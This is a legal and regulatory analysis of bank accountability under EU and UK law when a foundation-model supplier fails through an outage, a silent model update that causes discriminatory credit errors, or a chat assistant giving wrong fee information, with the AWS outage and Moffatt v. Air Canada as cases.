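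The article sets no minimum for the performance targets. In a 30-day month, a nine-hour outage leaves the model available 98.75% of the time. The developer has broken the contract if it promised 99%, which allows 7.2 hours of downtime, but not if it promised 98.5%, which allows 10.8 hours. The bank could therefore have a contract that fully complies with DORA and still be unable to claim that the developer missed its availability target.

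The developer rents its computers from the cloud provider, which makes the provider its subcontractor for this service. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) sets the rules for subcontracting services that support critical functions. Before signing, the bank must establish that the developer can identify and assess its subcontractors, and must work out what would happen if one of them failed. The contract must make the developer responsible for what its subcontractors provide. The developer must also give notice of material changes to its subcontracting and wait until the bank has approved them or the objection period has ended. A developer with thousands of customers seems unlikely to cancel a move to another cloud because one bank objected, so the bank is probably better protected by reserving a right to end the contract if the developer goes ahead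 anyway.

Under the same rules, the contract must require the developer to keep the service going if a subcontractor fails "to meet its contractual obligations". That duty may not apply to a nine-hour outage if the developer's contract with the cloud provider allows one, because the provider has then arguably met its obligations. A careful bank would ask the developer to keep the service going if a subcontractor's service stops for any reason.

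According to Bauer Group's *RTS (EU) 2025/532*, the Commission rejected an earlier draft because its article on monitoring the subcontracting chain went further than DORA allowed. The final version still requires the bank to have the skills and staff to monitor the risks of subcontracted services.

### The UK subsidiary's four-hour tolerance

The UK rules require a firm to identify its important business services, which are the services to customers whose disruption could cause them intolerable harm or threaten the firm's soundness or the financial system. The firm must then set an impact tolerance for each, measured in time and, where useful, in other ways such as the number of customers affected. Since the end of March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances during "severe but plausible" disruption, whether they run the technology themselves or buy it. The FCA and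 the PRA have separate versions of the rules, so a bank may have two tolerances for one service.

Suppose the subsidiary treats payments as an important business service and decides that no payment should wait more than four hours for a fraud check. About 1,000 payments an hour need the check. When the model is unavailable, staff can check 300 an hour, starting with the oldest.

| Time | Payments needing a check since 8:00 | Checked by staff | Still waiting |
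|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 4,000 | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| 17:00 | 9,000 | 2,700 | 6,300 |

The subsidiary first exceeds its tolerance at 13:43, when a payment that arrived at 9:43 has been waiting for four hours. The longest wait is for the payment that staff are about to reach when the model returns at 17:00. It arrived at 10:42, so it has waited 6 hours and 18 minutes. As long as the model then clears the queue faster than new payments arrive, a simple formula gives the longest wait:

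longest wait = length of the outage × (1 − share of volume that staff can handle)

Here that is 9 × 0.7, or 6.3 hours. To keep every wait within four hours, the subsidiary would have needed enough staff for about 56% of normal volume. With its actual staff, it could have met that limit in an outage of up to 5 hours and 43 minutes.

The disruption also continues after the outage ends. If the model can check 3,000 payments an hour once it returns, and 1,000 new ones arrive each hour, it clears the queue shortly after 20:00. By then, about 4,400 payments have waited more than four hours.

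Staff could reduce the harm by checking payments for wages, rent and house purchases first. If these make up less than 30% of the volume, hardly any of them need to wait long. The other payments would wait longer, though, and the subsidiary would still exceed its tolerance. A tolerance that counted only time-critical payments might have produced a better plan.

Exceeding a tolerance does not prove a breach, because the subsidiary only has to be able to stay within it during severe but plausible disruption. A lot therefore depends on the scenarios it tested. If it tested only a two-hour outage, the longest wait would have been 1 hour and 24 minutes, comfortably within the tolerance, but the regulators would surely ask why it had not tested a longer one.

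The UK's outsourcing rules add requirements for the contract. They define outsourcing as a supplier performing an activity that the firm would otherwise undertake itself. A rented model only partly fits this definition, because the subsidiary would check its own payments but would never train a foundation model. The classification matters less because the PRA expects banks to control the risks of any material supplier arrangement, whether or not it counts as outsourcing. For material outsourcing, the PRA expects audit rights, conditions on subcontracting and tested continuity plans, much as DORA does. However, much of the PRA's detail is in supervisory guidance, while DORA's contract terms are binding law.

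### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A nine-hour outage is plausible because a longer one has already happened. On 20 October 2025, UK time, a failure in Amazon's northern Virginia cloud region took about fourteen and a half hours to resolve. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on.

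One program plans these addresses, and three independent copies of another program apply the plans. One copy was running unusually slowly and applied an old plan over a newer one, just as another copy was deleting old plans. The deletion left DynamoDB with no addresses, so other computers could not find it, and the software could not repair the damage by itself.

Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but by then the fault had spread. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers depends on DynamoDB. When the database returned, this system had so many servers to re-register that the attempts timed out before it could finish. Amazon had no established procedure for recovering from this. Virtual servers already running kept working, but for hours customers could not reliably start new ones. As with the subsidiary's payments, much of the disruption came from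 the backlog.

AWS reported that the failure also hit Amazon Connect, its call-centre service, and that callers heard busy tones or silence. A bank that had moved its telephone lines to Connect in that region would have lost them along with anything else it ran there. AWS also reported that some users of Redshift, its data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift rely on Virginia to look up their accounts. A bank could hardly have found that dependency in its contract.

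In the UK the outage hit Lloyds Banking Group's Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which restored their services after several hours, according to the IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*. The Independent reported 6,925 complaints about Lloyds at 9:31 that morning on Downdetector, a website where people report faults, though this is a poor measure of how many customers had trouble. Financial Institutions News reports that the outage also affected the London Stock Exchange Group's data services. In Australia, customers of the bank ANZ had problems on and off for much of the day, according to Retail Banker International's *AWS outage industry reaction*.

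The failure in Virginia stopped British banking apps even though Amazon has had data centres in the UK since 2016. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, offered two possible explanations in Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office*. The affected organisations may have designed their own systems to use the Virginia region, or bought software from another company whose product relied on it. The second closely resembles the hypothetical case, in which the developer alone chose the region the bank depends on.

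The UK authorities activated the framework they use to coordinate their response to a serious incident, Lucy Rigby, then the minister responsible for financial services, said in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Members of Parliament were more interested in why the Treasury had not yet designated Amazon for direct oversight. The Treasury did so in July 2026. Rigby's successor, Rachel Blake, wrote that designation "does not diminish the responsibilities of regulated firms", according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

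No fine over the outage is publicly known. Fines may still come, since TSB was fined more than four years after its failure. But a bank that restored its service within several hours may well have stayed within its impact tolerance.

EU figures suggest that supplier failures are common but often mild. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counted 3,383 major incidents at financial firms. Almost a third began with third parties, and about two thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions. The authorities linked unusually high numbers of reports to events in February, April and May, including a power cut across Spain and Portugal, but did not list October. They warned that one failure at a supplier shared by many small banks can produce dozens of major incidents.

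An outage like Amazon's is foreseeable enough that a bank has to plan for it. Microsoft's cloud failed the following week, and PublicTechnology listed NatWest among the organisations reportedly affected. A UK bank that still tests only for a two-hour outage would struggle to defend that choice.

### What AI law adds when the model gives no answer

The EU AI Act adds almost nothing here. Its list of high-risk uses excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the rules for high-risk systems don't apply to the payment checks. The bank's chat assistant must make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system, but this duty is irrelevant while the assistant is down. The developer, as the provider of a general-purpose model, must document the model and give information to companies that build on it, but the Act doesn't require it to keep the model available.

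Even if the bank's system were high-risk, the AI Act would impose only a limited duty. It requires high-risk systems to be robust against errors and faults, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. A regulator could perhaps argue that a credit-scoring system with no backup was not robust, but DORA already covers the same problem in far more detail.

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Rigby told the Treasury Committee in November 2025 that the existing financial rules struck the right balance because they apply whatever technology a firm uses. That is reasonable at least for outages, since a six-hour payment delay causes the same trouble whether the unavailable component is a foundation model or an ordinary database.

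### Who is answerable for the nine hours

The EU bank answers to its supervisor for its planning, testing and contracts, and its board is ultimately responsible for them. The UK subsidiary answers to both the PRA and the FCA, and both could act over the same lack of preparation, as they did with TSB. The executive in charge of the subsidiary's operations would have to show that they took reasonable steps, and a realistic test of operating without the model would be good evidence.

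The developer was best placed to prevent this failure, because it could have kept a second copy of the model running in another region. Financial regulators cannot punish it for not doing so unless it has been designated for direct oversight. It owes the bank only what it promised in the contract, which usually caps its liability. This gap is fairly narrow, because the bank could have asked where the model ran before signing, and a bank that relied on a single region for its payments without an adequate fallback would deserve much of the criticism.

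The cloud provider answers mainly to the developer, which rents the computers that failed. If the contracts follow the European Commission's rules, the cloud provider, as a subcontractor, must also give the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the developer gives them. Whether the bank could enforce these rights in court depends on how the contracts are written and on national contract law. The rights would let the bank examine the cloud provider's recovery plans but would not oblige the provider to keep the model running. The bank's own contract with the cloud provider does not help either, because it covers the region where the bank's application runs, which did not fail.

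## A model update makes credit decisions wrong while every system stays up

The bank also uses the foundation model to help decide who gets a personal loan. Its credit tool sends an applicant's bank statements to the model, which sorts the payments into income, debts and other spending and recommends approving or refusing the loan. An employee confirms each recommendation, usually within seconds. The tool handles 10,000 applications a week and wrongly rejects 2% of them, meaning that those applicants met the bank's own lending criteria.

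One Monday the developer replaces the model with a new version without telling anyone. The new version is better at most tasks, but it often mistakes regular transfers abroad for loan repayments, so people who support relatives in another country seem to have more debt than they do. It makes the same mistake, less often, with transfers to shared household accounts. Wrongful rejections rise from 2% to 5% of applications and stay there for six weeks, until the bank traces a customer's complaint to the update. The extra 3% of 60,000 applications is 1,800 people.

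| Applicants | Applications a week | Wrongly rejected before | Wrongly rejected after | Extra wrongful rejections in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly send money abroad | 2,000 | 2% | 11% | 1,080 |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 2% | 3.5% | 720 |
| All | 10,000 | 2% | 5% | 1,800 |

People who send money abroad make up a fifth of the applicants but 60% of the extra rejections. Many of them, or their parents, were born in another country. The bank may therefore have committed indirect discrimination, even though ethnicity was not an input to the model. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification.

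### Why nobody notices for six weeks

The model still answers every request in the usual time and format, so it doesn't trigger the alarms that a cloud outage would. The bank's loan records don't help much either. The bank learns that it should have refused some loans when the borrowers stop paying, but it rarely learns which rejected applicants it should have approved, because they borrow elsewhere or give up.

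If the bank normally rejects 3,000 of its 10,000 weekly applications, the update raises that to about 3,300. Chance would usually move the weekly total by fewer than 100, so the jump would stand out in the first week if the mix of applicants stayed the same. But an advertising campaign or a change in interest rates can shift the total just as much, and a manager may well attribute the increase to weaker applicants.

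A fixed test would be more reliable. Every night, the bank could run the tool on the same 1,000 old applications, for which experienced staff have already agreed on the right decisions. The old version would wrongly reject about 20 of them and the new one about 50. A change in the mix of applicants could not explain the difference, because the applications are the same.

The bank would also have to compare results between groups to see that one suffers most, and this is hard for a lender that doesn't record ethnicity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, now allows providers and deployers to use such sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they apply the listed safeguards.

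The bank might also have avoided the update. Developers often let customers choose between a general name that always points to the newest model and a dated version that stays the same until the developer retires it. A bank that used the general name for credit decisions took an avoidable risk. If the bank chose a dated version and the developer changed the model anyway, only the developer could have prevented the fault, although the bank could still have caught it early.

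### Credit scoring as a high-risk use

Suppose first that the update comes in 2028, when the AI Act's rules for credit tools will apply. Point 5(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The bank's tool fits this description.

The Act exempts some systems on the list if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare an assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Working out people's debts from their bank statements to predict whether they will repay a loan is very likely profiling, so a bank probably could not claim the exemption by arguing that its model only sorts payments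 and that an ordinary formula then produces the recommendation. That argument would also be a poor reason for lighter rules here, because the error arose in the sorting.

### If the bank built the tool itself

A bank that builds its own credit tool on a developer's model is both the provider and the deployer of the tool, while the developer remains the provider of the model. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, reaches the same conclusion about a company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose AI system. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, even if it made no technical changes.

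As provider, the bank has to make the tool comply with Articles 9 to 15. Article 9 requires the bank to run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use, including tests against measures and thresholds it has set beforehand. A bank that rents a model can easily foresee that the developer will replace it, so the process should cover a replacement.

Article 10 requires the provider to use relevant and sufficiently representative training, validation and test data, and to look for bias. The bank can meet these requirements for its own test data, but it cannot examine the developer's training data. The bank must also keep its technical documentation up to date (Article 11), and the tool must record events automatically (Article 12). If those logs include the model's version number, an investigator needs only minutes to find the day the trouble started.

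Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the tool effectively, which includes noticing unexpected results, avoiding over-reliance on its output, and overriding it. The employee who confirms a recommendation within seconds probably sees only the sorted totals. To catch the error, the employee would need to see which payments the model counted as debts and have time to check them.

Article 15 fits this failure best. It requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The Act sets no figure, so a regulator would have to decide whether a 5% error rate is too high. However, the provider must declare the tool's accuracy in its instructions for use. A bank that declared a 2% error rate would struggle to defend 5%, and even more to defend the 11% among people who send money abroad. Once the bank has reason to think that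 the tool no longer complies, it must immediately correct, disable or withdraw the tool under Article 20.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, including procedures for managing modifications. A bank meets most of this article by following the governance rules in EU financial law, but it must still meet the article's requirements on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. Serious incidents include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so the discrimination might count as one.

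### If the bank bought the tool from a vendor

If a software vendor built the tool on the developer's model and sells it to many banks, the vendor is the provider and takes on the duties in Articles 9 to 17. The bank is then only a deployer and has fewer duties, under Article 26. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the tool presents a risk to people's rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the vendor and the authority that enforces the Act.

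A bank meets the AI Act's monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial law. The bank therefore does not need two monitoring programmes, but for the same reason the Act adds little pressure on a bank with weak monitoring to improve it.

Article 27 requires a lender to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The lender must describe who the tool is likely to affect and how it could harm them, and update the assessment if something important changes. An assessment that considered only the old version would be out of date from the day of the update, but the lender cannot revise it for a change it hasn't heard about.

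Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly harms them, and of the decision's main elements. An applicant who learns that the bank counted the €400 she sends her mother each month as a loan repayment can point out the mistake at once. Good explanations to the first few applicants who asked might have ended the failure within days, though many people who are refused a loan never ask why.

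A bank that bought its AI tool can still become its provider under the AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's copy of the current text, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. A bank that sells everything under its own brand could easily do the first by mistake. Schnurr describes an employer that uses the vendor's settings to change how a recruitment system ranks people, and considers it unclear whether that is a substantial modification. A bank that adjusts the cut-off score in a credit tool would face the same doubt.

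### Does anyone have to announce the update?

In both variants, the developer knew about the new version first and could have warned everyone with one message. No article of the AI Act plainly requires such a warning, although several come close.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that describe any changes the provider planned at the time of its first assessment, and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates. The bank therefore gets some information from the vendor. But the article doesn't require the developer to tell the vendor anything, so the vendor may not know about an update in time to describe it to the bank.

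Article 53 applies to the developer directly. A provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their systems, so that they understand what it can and cannot do. Because the documentation must include at least the model's release date and the maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the developer has to revise it for a new version, but under this article it does not have to send the revision to anyone before the release. The documentation describes the model in general and is unlikely to mention how it treats transfers abroad. Developers of the most capable models have further duties, but these concern much larger dangers than wrong credit decisions.

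Article 25 contains two duties to cooperate. Article 25(2) applies when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example when the bank builds its credit tool on a ready-made general-purpose assistant rather than directly on the model. The original provider must then help the new one. The July amendments state that this help includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and many developers will probably say so in their terms.

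Article 25(4) is the more promising of the two. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to set out, in a written agreement, the information and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendments added "AI model" to the list of components, so a model developer can no longer argue that the article doesn't cover it. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that the European Parliament's negotiators wanted to extend the duties to model providers and let authorities punish breaches, and the final text does both. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

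The article does not list what the agreement must cover. There is a good argument that it should include notice of updates, because a provider cannot keep its tool accurate, its documents current and its modifications under control without knowing when the model changes. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, observes that suppliers may know about updates and emerging risks that the provider of the high-risk system does not know about.

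Schnurr would nevertheless limit the suppliers' duties. They would apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. A supplier could refuse requests that do not relate to a specific obligation, and could rule out high-risk uses in its terms unless its own conduct showed that it accepted them. Schnurr argues that a supplier with many customers could otherwise be overwhelmed by vague and costly requests, and might stop serving high-risk users altogether. Microsoft, which sells access to foundation models, was one of the companies that supported the series in which both of Schnurr's papers appeared, though Schnurr writes in a personal capacity. The worry about cost is reasonable for customised tests or detailed questionnaires, but weak for update notices, because the developer can send the same message to every customer without revealing trade secrets.

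| Article of the AI Act | Bank built the tool | Bank bought the tool | Advance notice of an update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13: instructions for use | Bank writes its own | Vendor informs bank | Planned changes and maintenance only |
| 25(2): help from the original provider | Developer helps bank, if bank adapted a ready-made system | Developer helps vendor, if vendor did so | Not expressly |
| 25(4): written agreement | Developer and bank | Developer and vendor | Only if the agreement includes it |
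| 53: model documentation | Developer informs bank | Developer informs vendor | No, but the documents must stay current |

Article 25(4) gives a bank that buys its tool no right to an agreement with the developer, because the vendor is the provider. Schnurr recommends passing information through the contracts, from developer to vendor to bank. This is practical, but a single carelessly written contract can stop the information from reaching the bank.

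Resilience law may do more here than AI law. It already applies, and DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include performance targets and supplier warnings. If the targets cover only availability and speed, the developer met all of them during the six weeks. A bank could add a target for accuracy on its 1,000 test applications, and the developer would then have to report any update that might cause the model to miss it. A large developer would probably not agree to this, since it cannot see the test and does not design its models for one bank's loans. A simpler clause, requiring 30 days' notice of any new version and access to the old one in the meantime, seems much easier to obtain.

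### When an update makes the tool a new system

When a high-risk system is substantially modified, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider of a credit tool carries out the assessment itself, with no outside inspector.

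Schnurr considers almost the same case, in which a vendor replaces the foundation model under a recruitment system with a newer version that significantly affects the system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on which changes the first assessment anticipated, so providers have a reason to define those changes broadly. The bank could state in advance, for example, that it will accept a new version that wrongly rejects no more than 25 of the 1,000 test applications and treats no group much worse than the others. A version that passes this test is then a planned change, but the developer's update was not one, because it would have failed and nobody ran the test before it went live.

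Under Article 25(1), any "other third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this rule made the developer the provider of the bank's credit tool, in place of the bank, on the Monday of the update. The duty would then fall on the company that made the change. But a court would probably reject that reading, because the developer altered its own model, which thousands of products share, and it can hardly manage the risks of a credit tool it has never seen. The bank would then remain the provider, and its tool would need a new assessment because of a change the bank neither made nor knew about.

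Official guidance could settle this. In June 2026, Schnurr said the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The Act had also required the Commission to explain by 2 February 2026, with practical examples, which systems are high-risk. Banks therefore have to draft contract terms now that may conflict with the guidelines later.

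### The postponement to December 2027

The rules for credit tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for all uses listed in Annex III. According to the recitals, the date moved because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were both late. According to Schnurr, the Commission had first proposed starting the rules when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states preferred a fixed date.

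The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the duties of providers, deployers and suppliers, including Articles 25 to 27. Article 53 was already in force and remains so. Article 86, on explanations, is in a different chapter, so the postponement does not cover it. A rejected applicant could argue that Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because it refers directly to the list in Annex III. The bank could reply that no credit tool is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The dispute has limited practical importance because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and other EU law largely provides one for automated credit decisions.

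A high-risk system already in service on 2 December 2027 stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. A bank therefore has a reason to launch its credit tool in November 2027 and then leave it unchanged. If replacing the foundation model counts as a significant design change, the developer could end the bank's exemption without knowing it. If it doesn't, the tool could run for years on a series of new models without ever meeting the requirements. That would defeat much of the purpose of the rules, so regulators will probably treat a replacement as a significant change, at least when it noticeably alters the tool's decisions.

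### The law that applies until then

If the update happens in December 2026, the bank is still answerable under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It must process personal data fairly and keep it accurate, and recording a gift to a relative as a loan repayment is plainly inaccurate. People also have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions that are purely automated. Even under the main exceptions, they can demand that a person reconsider the decision.

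Even if an employee confirms each decision, the bank would find it difficult to argue that its decisions are not purely automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In 2025 it held, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach the result. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough. The bank could do this by rerunning an application without the transfers abroad.

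The new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers similar rights, under national laws that had to apply from 20 November 2026. A lender that uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness must tell rejected applicants that it did so, and they can ask for an explanation and a human review. The directive also forbids certain kinds of discrimination. But its main rule on creditworthiness aims to stop lenders from making loans that people cannot repay. Wrongly refusing a loan doesn't cause that problem, so the 1,800 applicants get more help from the rules on review than from the duty to assess them properly.

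Banking law requires sound and well-defined criteria for granting credit. In its 2020 guidelines on lending, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, expects banks that use automated models to understand them, check the quality of their output regularly, and have procedures to detect and prevent bias. A supervisor could cite these guidelines to criticise the bank for having no nightly test.

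All of these laws put the duty on the bank, or in some circumstances on a vendor that handles personal data. Until December 2027, the developer's only clear public duty concerning the update is to revise its documentation under Article 53. If the developer changed a dated version that the bank had chosen because it was supposed to stay the same, the law leaves a gap, because only the developer could have prevented the fault and no regime required it to give a warning. The written agreement under Article 25(4) will narrow that gap only if regulators read it as including notice. A rejected applicant may have a claim for compensation, though the loss from a refused loan is hard to prove.

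### How much of the AI Act repeats banking law

The more likely problem for the bank is that two sets of rules apply at once. The EBA compared the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with existing banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring and creditworthiness, and found no significant contradictions. It sent the results to the Commission in a letter dated 21 November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025).

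It sorted the AI Act's requirements into three groups by the relief they offer a bank. A bank meets the first group, which includes most of the quality management system and the deployer's monitoring, by following financial law. For the second, it can combine the AI Act work with its work under financial law, for instance by covering AI risks in its existing risk management or keeping a tool's logs with its other banking records. The third group, which includes data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity, offers no such relief.

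Banks already have rules on these subjects. DORA has detailed rules on cybersecurity, for example, and the EBA's lending guidelines deal with data quality and human intervention. Without relief, a bank that follows these rules still has to show separately that it meets the AI Act. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* gives examples of how closely the two sets of rules can match, even for ordinary tasks. The EBA paired the AI Act's duties to monitor, keep logs and report incidents with existing duties under the banking, payments and resilience laws.

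The amendments of July 2026 did little about this. They let the Commission switch off AI Act requirements that duplicate product-safety law, such as the rules for medical devices, but not those that duplicate financial law. They also confirm that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on digital products. This might help a vendor that sells a credit tool as software, but not a bank that builds one for its own use. The amendments don't treat compliance with DORA the same way.

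The duplication is probably tolerable in this case. One good test, run every night with results broken down by group, would serve as evidence under Articles 9, 10 and 15 of the AI Act, the GDPR and the EBA's guidelines. The extra work would mostly be presenting the same results in several formats. The AI Act is also generally enforced against a bank by its existing financial supervisor, so the data-protection authority should be the only unfamiliar regulator to which the bank has to explain its credit tool.

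### The PRA's principles on model risk

The bank's UK subsidiary uses the same tool and receives the same update, but the AI Act doesn't protect its British customers. The nearest UK equivalent to the Act's technical requirements is a set of principles on model risk that the PRA has applied since May 2024. Under these principles, a bank should keep an inventory of its models and rank them by risk, put a senior manager in charge, develop and use models carefully, have independent staff validate them, and limit the damage when a model performs badly.

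The PRA defines a model broadly enough to include one that turns bank statements into a written recommendation, so its principles cover generative AI, which the American agencies left out of their new guidance in April. The PRA expects a bank that buys a model to make sure someone has validated it to the bank's own standards, and to monitor the results. The subsidiary would not meet that expectation if it validated the old version and assumed that the new one behaves the same way.

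The principles are supervisory expectations, not binding rules, and they formally cover only banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A small subsidiary may well not have that permission. It would still be subject to the Consumer Duty and to British equality and data-protection law, so its regulators could act on the unfair rejections without relying on the principles.

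The PRA's principles deal with a silent update better than the AI Act does, because they focus on whether the bank keeps checking the model and do not depend on whether a change was "substantial". The AI Act covers companies outside the bank better, because it will oblige suppliers to cooperate, whereas the PRA's principles put no duty on the developer.

### A lender that answered for its model

In July 2025 Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. Campbell alleged that Earnest's automated lending models had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. One model used the average default rate at the college an applicant had attended, which lowered the scores of people from certain colleges however reliably they paid their own debts. Another rule automatically rejected applicants who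 were not citizens or permanent residents. Campbell also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons.

Massachusetts brought the case under existing consumer-protection and fair-lending law. In the settlement, Earnest agreed to write policies for its use of AI, to test its models for discrimination and to report to the attorney general on its compliance. A settlement does not bind other courts, and no judge decided whether the allegations were true.

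Like transfers abroad, the college default rate seems neutral but can lead a lender to treat ethnic groups differently. Earnest chose the factors its models would use, however, while the bank never decided to count family support as debt. That difference might reduce a penalty, but it would not excuse the lack of testing, which was among the attorney general's main complaints. If the bank had compared rejection rates between groups each week, it could have seen the problem after the first 180 extra rejections among people who send money abroad and switched the tool off before the other 900.

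## A customer assistant gives wrong information or makes an unwanted payment

The bank's UK subsidiary sells a current account that is free for six months and then costs £10 a month. For eight weeks, its chat assistant tells people that the free period lasts twelve months. The assistant uses the foundation model to write answers from a folder of product documents, where someone at the bank has left a leaflet for last year's twelve-month offer. In those eight weeks, 12,000 people open the account, 3,000 of them after asking the assistant about the fee.

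The fee begins in the seventh month, and by the end of the first year each of these customers has paid £60 that they did not expect to pay. When the wrong answers stop, the subsidiary still has about four months before the first fees are due. It could give the 3,000 customers the twelve free months they were expecting, losing up to £180,000 in fees. But it can find them only if it has kept the conversations and can match each one to an account. Otherwise the only safe remedy is to extend the free period for all 12,000, which could cost £720,000.

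### What the Consumer Duty requires of the bank

Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has applied to products on sale. Its main rule, on good outcomes for retail customers, is very general, so the FCA added more specific ones. A firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Further rules cover product design, price, customer understanding and customer support.

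Harm is foreseeable if a prudent firm could reasonably have expected it at the time. Every bank knows that chat assistants sometimes state false things confidently, and an old leaflet in the folder makes a false answer about fees even more likely. The Duty doesn't require a bank to prevent every mistake. A subsidiary that removed old documents and tested its assistant thoroughly could defend a single wrong answer, but it would have trouble defending one repeated for eight weeks.

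The rules on understanding require a firm to give customers the information they need to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. The subsidiary would have a weak defence if it relied on the correct period in the account's terms, which every customer accepted, because the customers asked a direct question when they were deciding and the bank's own assistant answered it wrongly. Firms should also test important communications before customers see them. The bank cannot test every answer in advance when the assistant writes each one afresh, but it can stop the model from writing the most important facts itself, for example by having the application insert fees and dates directly from the price list.

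A firm must also monitor the outcomes its customers get, and its board must review the results at least once a year. Suppose the assistant holds 100,000 conversations a week and 1,000 of them concern the free period. If staff read 100 random conversations each week, the chance that at least one contains the wrong answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, in the first week and about 87% over two weeks. Staff would also need to know the correct fee to notice the mistake. A cheaper method is to ask the assistant the same 200 common questions every night and compare its answers with the price list, which would have exposed this mistake on the first night. Waiting for complaints would have been worst, because most customers would complain only when the fee appeared.

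When a firm finds that it has caused foreseeable harm, the Duty requires it to act in good faith to put matters right, including redress where appropriate. The firm cannot wait for each customer to complain. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to the ombudsman or bring other claims in court.

The Duty does not apply to the developer, but that leaves no gap in responsibility here, because the bank controlled the folder and could easily have checked the answers. The same would be true if there had been no leaflet and the model had invented the twelve months. The developer might then have reduced the risk through better training, but the nightly questions would still have revealed the error.

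### Can a chatbot answer for itself?

Air Canada has already tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot in a similar case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver to Toronto on the airline's website. According to the airline's chatbot, customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page explaining this policy.

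In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one page more than another or check one against the other. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

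The decision does not bind British courts or other Canadian courts. It also rested on a finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A company with good evidence of testing might have done better, but its defence would rest on its own care and would not make the chatbot responsible.

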